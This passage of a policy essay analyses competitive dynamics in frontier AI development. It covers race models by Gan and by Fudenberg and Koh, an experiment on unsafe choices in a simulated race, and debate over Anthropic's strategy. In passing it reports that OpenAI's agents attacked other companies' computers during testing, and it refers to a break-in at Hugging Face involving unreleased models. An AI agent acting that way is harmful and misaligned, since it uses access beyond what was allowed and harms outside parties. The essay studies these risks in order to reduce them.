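Here *F* is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of having a model with that capability in use, and it builds up every month. The term *k*(*F*) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, so it builds up with each increase in capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows steadily. A year's worth of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

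The monthly hazards over the whole period add up to a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). At full speed *H* is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, which the developers cross in the last three months.

Going slower therefore means that the developers spend longer with models that are already dangerous, but know more about safety when they reach each new level. In Gan's baseline the second effect is much larger. When all three developers are going at full speed, one more month of delay lowers *H* by 0.083, or "8.3% a month".

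Slowing down also costs less time than one might expect. If *x* is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, the arrival time *T*, in months, satisfies

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

At *x* = 0.5 this gives 18 months. If the developers halve their research to *x* = 0.25, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 3.586 and *T* is 22.1 months. Halving research delays arrival by only about four months, because computing power keeps growing and a slower developer has more of it for the later stages. If all three did this, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 66%. To delay arrival to 69 months, they would have to cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to stopping it.

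### Why three developers go faster than they would choose together

A catastrophe caused by any of the three developers destroys all of them, so each has a strong reason to be careful. Two forces work against this caution.

Competition raises the risk a developer will accept partly through the hazard externality. When one of three developers delays by a month, it removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. The reduction protects its two rivals as much as itself, but it bears the whole loss from delaying. Gan uses the term more narrowly than this report does, counting only the losses of the other developers and not those of everyone else.

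Developers also compete for a commercial prize. One of the three companies wins a prize worth half of their combined value. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time instead of a third. The market is not winner-take-all, because customers can switch to a better model that comes out later.

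Arriving a month later lowers a developer's expected value by about 0.25% because its profits come later, and by about 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. Its own delay brings only a third of the hazard reduction that a delay by all three developers would, so it will agree only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25%. If a common rule slowed all three together, nobody's odds would get worse and only the 0.25% would count, so each would accept a month's delay for 1/33 of the hazard reduction it requires when competing.

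A competing developer's threshold is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, compared with *r* under a common rule. Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize share, and κ is the contest's sensitivity to time.

The table gives Gan's results. The 37 months in the fifth row follows from the arrival formula.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
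| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers, each counting its rivals' losses as its own | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by a year at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
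| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row is the one that would maximise the three companies' combined value. It leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what it would gain from having better AI sooner. The companies' own interests, if properly coordinated, would favour almost six years of near-standstill. Of the paper's results, this is the least likely to happen. A government might just manage to enforce a one-year delay, but the table still gives a 47% probability of catastrophe in that case.

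The share of the racing that comes from the contest depends on whether one first removes the contest or the developers' disregard for their rivals' losses. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If the developers first start to count their rivals' losses, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the total gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Ignoring rivals' losses triples every private reason to hurry, including the prize.

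For readers who think 75% is far too high, Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule for all developers then lowers the probability to 3.8%. Competition explains 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, an average of 44%. The hazard externality therefore explains more of the gap, and competition is the main cause only if the danger is very high.

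### What would slow the race

More competitors make the problem worse. With a fourth developer, each has another rival to take the prize from and accounts for a smaller share of the total hazard. The risk threshold for accepting a month's delay rises from 5.0% with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. This assumes that adding a developer doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed. If each newcomer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated. Both results are at odds with competition policy, which usually treats more rivals as an improvement.

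One developer's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If one developer cuts its research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point reduction is 27% of what the rule achieves when it binds everybody. It would still be a very large reduction for one company to achieve, even if the company gave up most of its hope of the prize. The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were smaller, they would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

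Complete openness does as well as a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would speed up all three, so each would weigh the whole added hazard against its own gain. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but they considered teams that know how strong their rivals are, whereas these developers can use their rivals' findings.

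Real openness would fall well short of this. Gan points out that publication takes time, that developers would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read the findings. He doesn't discuss the risk that someone could use the published findings to attack a power grid, because his model covers only AI systems that escape control or pursue the wrong goals.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits but to no limit on speed. He finds that the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from going faster. It could still reduce risk if, for example, the audits led every developer to give 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. The developers would respond by raising capability research to 75% of their computing power, leaving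 less for customers, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, the developers would again go faster, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the safety gain.

That last point may be the most useful for judging actual safety work. A developer that becomes better at safety will use part of the improvement to move faster, much as drivers with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely.

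### What the numbers rest on

These figures describe a scenario, as Gan himself says, and are not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months, the 75%, and the number of companies come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that its subtitle calls "tentative". To decide how quickly safety research reduces risk, Gan uses a judgment from the same example, that strict government oversight would cut the 75% to about 40%.

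He also assumed the 50% research share, then chose a contest strong enough to make developers want it. This more or less settled in advance how much the contest would add to the threshold. He can fairly claim only that if developers do race at 50%, and if a month's delay is worth 8.3%, then impatience and the hazard externality can't explain their speed, because together they justify a threshold of just 0.75%.

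Under some assumptions the fitting fails, because no strength of competition makes developers settle on 50%. This happens if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because each month with dangerous models is then so risky that hurrying through the period has some appeal even without competition. It also happens if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the externality already push developers beyond 50% without any prize. Finally, it happens if safety research is so slow that a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49%.

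The 11.8% limit matters most because many informed people's estimates are near or below it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%, and Amodei's range starts at 10%. Those figures allow for the possibility that nobody reaches a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figures for this model should be higher, though it is unclear by how much. Developers might still race even if the fitting fails. In the model, with a nine-month takeoff and competition at its usual strength, they put 95% of their computing power into capability research.

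I think another assumption matters more, that waiting teaches people how to make AI safe. Without it, delay only adds months of exposure, and developers would not slow down whether they were competing or following a common rule. In the baseline, researchers learn as fast from weak AI models as from strong ones. If they need the strongest models to learn how to control them, several years of near-standstill at the beginning would achieve much less than the table suggests, and it would be better to save the delay for later. The model can't represent that strategy because each developer picks one research share and keeps it throughout. In games where firms can stop, a high enough risk can end the race.

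The basic mechanism also has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race adjusted how safely they played in response to their opponent's last move, and their attitudes to risk alone did not explain this.

### Why competition hasn't ruined safety elsewhere

Aviation is evidence against the view that competition pushes companies to give up safety. Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, and flying has become extraordinarily safe. According to Bauranov's *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026), fatal accidents fell from 10 per 100 million miles in the 1930s to 0.1 in the 1970s, and aviation is now another thousand times safer. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in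 98 million. Gupta (2020) reports that a study of the industry found a gentle "race to the top" on safety.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, raised the same question about drug companies, which also gain a great deal by being first to market, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They answered that companies in established industries now bear much more of the cost of their failures, because regulators set minimum standards, courts award damages, and customers avoid products with a bad reputation. Companies still race, but these pressures have raised the "bottom" to a level that most people accept.

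They also doubted that racing is always worthwhile. Companies that enter a market late can copy the pioneer's research and avoid its mistakes, and they often do better. Where that is true, a developer loses little by moving more slowly, and most of the pressure in both models disappears. Followers have trailed the frontier by about seven months, which suggests that copying is fairly easy in AI. But an early lead would be more valuable if recursive self-improvement let the leader widen it.

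Competition can compromise safety even in aviation, where Boeing had strict rules, a long safety tradition and customers who could buy from Airbus. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing had been under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with a new Airbus model, and that production pressures had jeopardised safety. It also blamed the regulator for repeated and serious failures.

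For AI, each of the protections is weaker. Customers provide the strongest one, but they protect mainly themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt strangers. A chatbot that invents facts annoys the people who pay for it, so its developer can make money by fixing the problem, and fierce competition may well make the developer try harder. A developer that lowers the chance of a rare catastrophe from 2% to 1% has done far more good, but it has nothing to show customers and may have lost three months of development time.

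A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and nobody can collect damages after a disaster that destroys the courts. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, which the largest technology companies could pay themselves. He doubts that forcing OpenAI or xAI to keep $20 billion in reserve would much change how Sam Altman or Elon Musk behaves, given what they believe is at stake in the race. He would instead require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that had no interest in which of them won and could demand the same precautions from all. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so the conclusion suits his employer, but his reasoning fits the models well, because a single insurer that could refuse cover would act somewhat like a rule that applied to every developer.

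If liability did work, it could reduce the risk considerably. Gan doesn't model the courts, but the probability of catastrophe in his model drops from 75% to 33% when each developer counts its rivals' losses as its own, which gives some idea of the effect. Counting the public's losses as well would presumably lower it further.

That leaves regulation, which made aviation safe over many decades, largely through the study of accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board has investigated more than 153,000 accidents since 1967, Bauranov reports, and since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report near-misses confidentially. AI developers could set up a similar reporting system now to collect near-misses such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but they can't count on having decades of survivable accidents to learn from. Askell and colleagues add that regulators may not be able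 to tell how risky a system is, and that AI companies can move to another country more easily than most companies can.

The checks would also have to come earlier. Regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers and approve a drug before a company sells it, but OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' computers while OpenAI was still testing them. A closer comparison might be the permission a drug company needs before it gives a new compound to its first human volunteer.

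## When a leading developer would slow down, and whether those behind are less careful

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace of AI development might be better but "would require some coordination". Amodei, sitting beside him, expected human-level AI sooner and said he wished Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years were right. The moderator told Amodei he could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He said that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, only the competition between himself and Hassabis would remain, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out.

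In another session, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. He said, "I think so." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* concluded that the executives were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma.

This may not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would still race after the other had stopped. If Hassabis and Amodei would stop once they were sure that everyone else had, they are in an assurance game, where the obstacle is doubt about the other side. Reliable information about rivals may be enough to solve an assurance game, while a prisoner's dilemma also needs a penalty for cheating. The Davos remarks fit either game, because in both everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, an executive could sincerely call for a pause and still be tempted to break it.

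Two economists, Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, have worked out how the answer depends on the level of danger.

### How dangerous the race must be before pacing pays

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each develop at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change speed at any time. A *safety threshold* marks the most capable system that existing safety work can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. When that company is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits.

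A company's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate *β*. When both race, each company's profit therefore grows at *α* − *β*.

Suppose the two companies are level and exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant *λ* per year. Each company discounts future profit at a rate *r*.

1. If both race forever, each dollar of current annual profit is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)), because the risk of disaster works like an extra discount.
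2. If both pace along the threshold, profit grows more slowly, at *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no risk. The same dollar is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).
3. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if *r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) is no larger than *r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*).
4. The discount rate cancels, which leaves *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth companies give up by pacing. If safety work advances at half the speed of a full race (*g* = 0.5) and racing makes profits grow by 0.1 a year, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year. With a discount rate of 0.15 and a hazard of 0.06, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit and racing about 9.1.

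Profit growth of 0.1 a year is very low for this industry. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic's revenue had gone from $100 million to $10 billion in two years. If joint racing produced growth like that, *α* − *β* would be about 2.3 and the cutoff about 1.15, which means a 68% chance of disaster within a year. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because revenue isn't profit, tenfold growth can't last, and a company that paced could keep finding customers for its existing models. But a company growing very fast has much more to lose by pacing, so it would need to believe the danger was correspondingly larger to choose pacing.

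The model also includes no harm from a disaster except lost profit, so executives with other reasons to be careful would want to slow down at a lower level of hazard.

### Why two companies may race when both would rather pace

Even if both companies would be better off pacing, each can choose only its own strategy. We therefore look for *equilibria*, which are pairs of strategies where neither company can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

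Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), companies that are level with each other can't sustain pacing, because either can race and be sure of at least the payoff from both racing. Racing stops being an equilibrium only above a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. If a leader at the threshold slows to *g* while its rival races regardless, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth and avoids the hazard for a while, but its rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. When both slow down, each also gains (1 − *g*)*β* because its rival does it less damage. Joint restraint is therefore worthwhile at a lower level of danger than restraint by one company.

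With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.1, the regions are:

| Hazard above the threshold | Is joint racing an equilibrium? | Is joint pacing an equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.05 a year | Yes | No |
| 0.05 to 0.10 a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.10 a year | No | Yes |

The middle row fits what Hassabis and Amodei described. Both companies would be better off if both paced, but if each expects the other to race, both will race.

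In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind always races. The leader either slows down at once or goes some way past the threshold first, then pauses until safety work or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level and safety work has caught up, they pace together. The follower's speed does no harm in this model because only the most capable system creates danger.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader has a small head start and the hazard rises with distance above the threshold. The leader earns 0.3448 per unit of current profit if it races. If it paces until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, it earns 0.3396, about 1.5% less. By the same formulas, it would earn about 0.370, or 7% more, if the rival paced from then on. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees more than about a 17% chance that its rival will do the same after catching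 up. That is a fairly low probability, which suggests that a leader could reasonably slow down to test a rival's intentions, provided it could see what the rival did next.

A leader can also pause too late. Systems already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety work catches up, so a late pause brings months of risk without any growth. In the constant-hazard example, with a hazard of 0.06 a year, two equally advanced companies would pause if safety work needed no more than about 11 months to catch up, and would do better to keep racing if it needed longer.

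Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because a developer that paces itself then gives up less growth. At *g* = 0.8 they fall to 0.02 and 0.04. Developers respond by going faster, as they do in Gan's model, but the extra speed adds no risk as long as they stay at the threshold.

But cooperation between companies doesn't guarantee a safe pace. When a company's own progress is valuable enough (*α* greater than *r* + *λ*), two companies can both earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing. So an agreement that suits the developers might still leave the public at risk.

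### What rivals can't see

In the middle range, two companies can sustain pacing if each threatens to race from then on should the other be caught going faster. The threat works only if someone notices the faster development in time.

Fudenberg and Koh study internal models by adding a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when the company deploys it. A company that secretly races during a delay of *L* years builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone can respond, and it keeps that lead after its rival starts racing too. If the danger is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the delay. If the danger is above the upper cutoff, pacing can last under any delay, because racing doesn't benefit a company even when its rival paces. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

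At a hazard of 0.06 in the example, the longest workable delay is about 2.1 years. This limit shrinks as the rates in the example rise. If they were all 23 times higher, so that profits grew tenfold a year, the limit would be about five weeks, and a developer could easily keep a model to itself for longer than that.

The model assumes that an internal system is harmless until its developer deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased AI models, is evidence against this assumption. If a system can be dangerous before deployment, a developer that cheats takes the risk before it earns anything from the system, which makes cheating less attractive. The public could then also be at risk from a race that nobody outside the companies knows about.

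Companies can benefit from letting outsiders report on their internal progress, because a rival that can check that progress has less reason to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having evaluators such as METR work inside the companies. A leader may also have more time to react than the length of its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because the follower would have fewer new ideas to copy.

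### Trust, and when more transparency makes things worse

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, look at companies that can stop only once and for good. Here the danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears when both have stopped. A company that treats its rival's technology as fixed will stop when

proportional growth in its own profit from further progress ≤ hazard.

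If another year of progress would raise its profit by 30%, it continues at a hazard of 0.2 a year and stops at 0.3.

If companies can see each other stop immediately, and all know that the others are rational, none goes past the point at which two equally advanced companies would meet this condition. A company that stops there knows that its last remaining rival will face the same calculation and stop too. The argument also applies to more than two companies. The stopping point isn't necessarily safe. In one example, companies tolerate a hazard of 0.3 when their market shares don't depend on who is ahead, and 0.8 when being ahead matters a lot. Even a company with no active rival would continue until the hazard outweighed its own gains.

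The reasoning breaks down if a company suspects that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but it need not be. A company that thought the danger was small would behave in the same way, and so would a government determined to win. What matters is how likely each company thinks it is that the other is rational:

- If trust is low, both companies race until there is a disaster, in every equilibrium.
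- With moderate trust, rational companies may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- With high trust, it pays to stop first. The chance that two rational companies race forever falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so doubling the odds cuts the upper limit on that chance to a quarter.

Faster news about rivals can destroy an agreement that depends on moderate trust. If a company can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by racing until it knows, and if both companies reason this way, neither stops. Even faster news solves this problem, because a company that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow almost immediately.

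Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example shows how large this effect can be. The hazard is 1 a year, equivalent to a 63% chance of disaster within a year, and each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes an average of 2.3 to 4 years to arrive, the companies can still agree to stop together. If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, they race until disaster. If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. The 8% is so low because, with this much danger, even a slim chance of ending the race is valuable.

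More transparency doesn't cause this harm when everyone knows the others are rational. The practical worry is therefore about rivals who distrust each other and can check on each other only slowly. For them, a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none. The dates in the example depend entirely on its invented numbers.

The calculation changes if stopping doesn't remove the danger, for instance because powerful systems remain in use. A company then compares its profit growth with *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ*′ is how much another year of development would add to the existing hazard, *λ*. For example, if *r* is 0.1, *λ*′ is 0.05 and profit growth is 0.2, the company stops when *λ* is 0.1, because the ratio is 0.25, but carries on when *λ* is 0.4, because the ratio is only 0.1. A company that already faces a high risk of losing everything has less reason to avoid a further risk,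 so developers can become less careful as their systems become more dangerous.

### What people did in a simulated race

These models assume that companies calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a race. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology.

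In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more straight away. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, but only the winner risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of that loss was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

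The prize gave players an incentive to take risks. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win and could expect about 99 units, even with the maximum risk at 90%.

The results supported none of the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how they played. Players chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum risk was 10%, but the researchers added that group later, with a different mix of nationalities.

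They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was how players responded to an opponent's last move. If both players had last played Safe, an opponent's switch to Unsafe was associated with a 0.607 increase in the player's log-odds of playing Unsafe in the next round. An increase of that size takes a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead went with a fall of 0.296 in the log-odds of playing Unsafe, enough to lower the probability from 50% to about 43%. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate was 0.466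 higher, so being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. In a simpler analysis that didn't separate these situations, a lead also went with slightly more Unsafe play, but not significantly.

The type of analysis the researchers registered in advance gives even weaker results. The effect of an opponent's Unsafe move is 0.282 and that of a one-step lead is −0.286, and neither is significant at the 5% level.

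Winners had on average played Unsafe more often than losers, which is awkward for the idea that the leader is the careful one. The rules guarantee this. Both players play the same number of rounds, and each Unsafe move adds half a step, so whoever plays Unsafe more often wins. A player who is one step ahead has played Unsafe exactly two more times than the opponent. Because playing carefully puts players behind in this game, the experiment can't cleanly separate how being behind affects people from what sort of people fall behind.

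### Leaders, followers and real companies

A company that is behind has a reason to hurry, but it isn't necessarily less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the second team can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the follower goes as fast as it can but adds no danger as long as the leader stays ahead and at the threshold. The leader's caution matters more there because the leader alone decides how far beyond the threshold the frontier goes.

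This depends on both companies having the same threshold. A follower with poor safeguards might become dangerous at a level of capability that the leader handles safely. If the leader paused to wait for such a rival, the rival could cause an accident before it caught up. A follower with good safeguards, on the other hand, would be working at levels of capability that the leader had already explored. A company's position in the race is a poor guide to the quality of its safety work.

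The leader's one clear advantage is that its lead gives it time to be careful. But it may have gained that lead by being less careful, as the winners did in the experiment. Whether a developer is ahead or behind is therefore only weak evidence of its character.

Companies also face different stakes from the players in these games. The experiment involved small sums, and an Unsafe move endangered only the player who made it. The setback applied only to winners, so a losing player could take risks freely. In a real race, a catastrophe would hit the follower too, which should make its executives more careful than a player who was behind. The finding that people copy a rival's unsafe behaviour is more likely to carry over, because a commercial race, like the experiment, gives competitors good reason to copy each other. Companies could also copy a rival's safe behaviour, since players were less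 likely to choose Unsafe when their opponents had just played Safe.

The two-company models also assume that both sides know the hazard, but real developers disagree about it. In the earlier example, a company that puts the yearly risk at 2% has no reason to slow down, even if its rival, which puts it at 8%, would gladly do so. Better evidence about the danger might therefore encourage restraint more than inspections would, because inspectors can show a company that its rival has slowed down but can't persuade it that slowing down is worthwhile.

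The number of companies also matters. Any number of companies could each stop on seeing the others stop, but only if they can all see everything the others do and trust each other. With five or six developers in at least two countries, a single company that the others believe will never stop could keep the rest going. Amodei was confident that he and Hassabis could settle things between them, but even assuming China had fallen behind, that left out OpenAI and xAI. By September 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had also voiced support for pacing. None of the four has shown that he would hold to a pause if the other three stopped first.

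## The argument that careful developers should lead

Until the leading developers agree to slow down, each has to decide whether to stop while the others carry on. According to the replacement argument, stopping alone would achieve nothing, because several organisations can build powerful AI and at least one of them will. By itself, this is a weak defence of continuing, since it shows only that stopping does no good. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that having a careful company near the front makes everyone safer.

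Amodei set out the case in November 2026. He thinks the danger depends heavily on how developers build AI, so a company that built it carefully, shared its safety methods and argued for sensible laws could lower the risk from its rivals' models as well as its own. He said the company should be judged by whether the overall risk from AI is lower than "what it would be if we didn't exist".

A company with the strongest models can also study them. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because working on alignment with the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Outsiders can't study a company's internal models without permission, and some jobs exist only inside these companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe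 Carlsmith explained that he was leaving a grant-making foundation in 2025 to help design Claude's character.

### The race to the top

Amodei expects good practice to spread in several ways. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public accounts of the risks help outsiders oversee the industry. He emphasizes competition for staff most. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and Amodei writes that many joined because of one responsible practice or another, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always "become much more interested in X". Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

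This is plausible, and Anthropic gives up almost nothing for it. But Amodei doesn't say what X was in any particular case, or whether the rivals who became interested went on to do it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise X to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits want.

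Recruitment probably also spreads some practices better than others. A rival can publish a safety policy or let in outside evaluators without losing much ground. It would lose far more ground by holding back a model for four months, which *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying Anthropic did with Mythos.

Some of the better evidence for the race to the top comes from a critic. The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) calls Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed" in the post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, but accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 also thinks that Anthropic's commercial success gives it a lot of influence over policy.

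Amodei distinguishes the race to the top from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to improve its rivals' behaviour, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that it still works from behind. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. If a company can improve its rivals' behaviour from second place, the extra influence from being first must alone justify the extra acceleration.

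Amodei once seemed to favour a position closer to second place. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes an older podcast in which he said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build models much bigger than those of other organisations.

### What joining has to achieve

Amodei's standard amounts to a comparison. Joining the race lowers the overall risk only if

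*q*(*R* − *r*) + *S* > *ma* + *C*.

The left side is the risk that the newcomer removes. *R* is the chance of catastrophe if a less careful developer builds the decisive system, *r* is the chance if the careful developer builds it, and *q* is the probability that the careful developer replaces the less careful one. *S* is the value of the careful developer's safety work, including what rivals copy and governments learn from it.

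The right side is the risk that the newcomer adds. Its entry makes powerful AI arrive *m* months sooner, and each lost month of preparation adds a risk of *a*. *C* is the risk from having one more competitor, which gives the others a reason to cut their testing short.

Here are two cases that differ only in *m*. The numbers are invented, and the risks are in percentage points.

| | Four months' acceleration | Six months' acceleration |
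| --- | --- | --- |
| Displacing a worse developer: 30% × (20 − 12) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Safety work | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Risk removed** | **3.9** | **3.9** |
| Acceleration, at 0.5 a month | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| One more competitor | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Risk added** | **3.0** | **4.0** |
| Effect of joining | 0.9 safer | 0.1 more dangerous |

The company does more good than harm as long as it brings powerful AI forward by less than 5.8 months. Nobody can estimate a company's effect on the whole field that precisely. Amodei writes that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy", but the record shows only what Anthropic did, not what would have happened otherwise. A sincere and competent company could easily be wrong about whether it does more good than harm.

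The value of a month also changes. If Amodei is right about the bacteria, a month lost in 2023 cost safety researchers little, while a month lost now costs them a lot. That makes Anthropic's early acceleration easier to defend and any further acceleration harder to defend. (It did cost governments time to prepare, which they could have used even when the models were weak.)

Leaving the race is a separate decision from joining it. A company that leaves can't undo the acceleration it has already caused, and its staff and customers may go to a less careful rival. So even a company that should never have started might be right to continue. It is also possible that a company was right to start but should now leave, if it has already shared most of its safety ideas and now mainly makes its rivals hurry.

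### How much a newcomer speeds up the others

The added risk from another developer is much higher in Gan's model of the race than in the table. In his scenario, going from two developers to three raises the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, so a careful newcomer would have to lower it by at least that much to avoid increasing the overall risk.

But a fifth developer adds no risk in that scenario, because the first four are already going as fast as they can. The objection to new entrants is therefore strongest when the field is small, since one more company makes little difference to the speed of a crowded field. Each careful company that joins also adds to the crowding, which strengthens the replacement argument for the next one.

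Gan assumes that all developers are equally careful, so his figures leave out the benefit that Anthropic claims to provide. But they suggest that *m* and *C* could be large enough to outweigh it.

### What a careful leader does with its lead

Displacing a worse developer is harder than building a system first. If followers trail by about seven months, the worse developer will build the same system seven months later unless something stops it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this as a "unilateralist's curse", in which several developers can each act alone and the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. The careful company therefore has to do something useful with its lead.

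The writer Scott Alexander has defended one plan for putting careful developers in the lead, which he calls Plan C. As Vitalik (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that take alignment seriously first widen their lead over the rest. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the others catch up.

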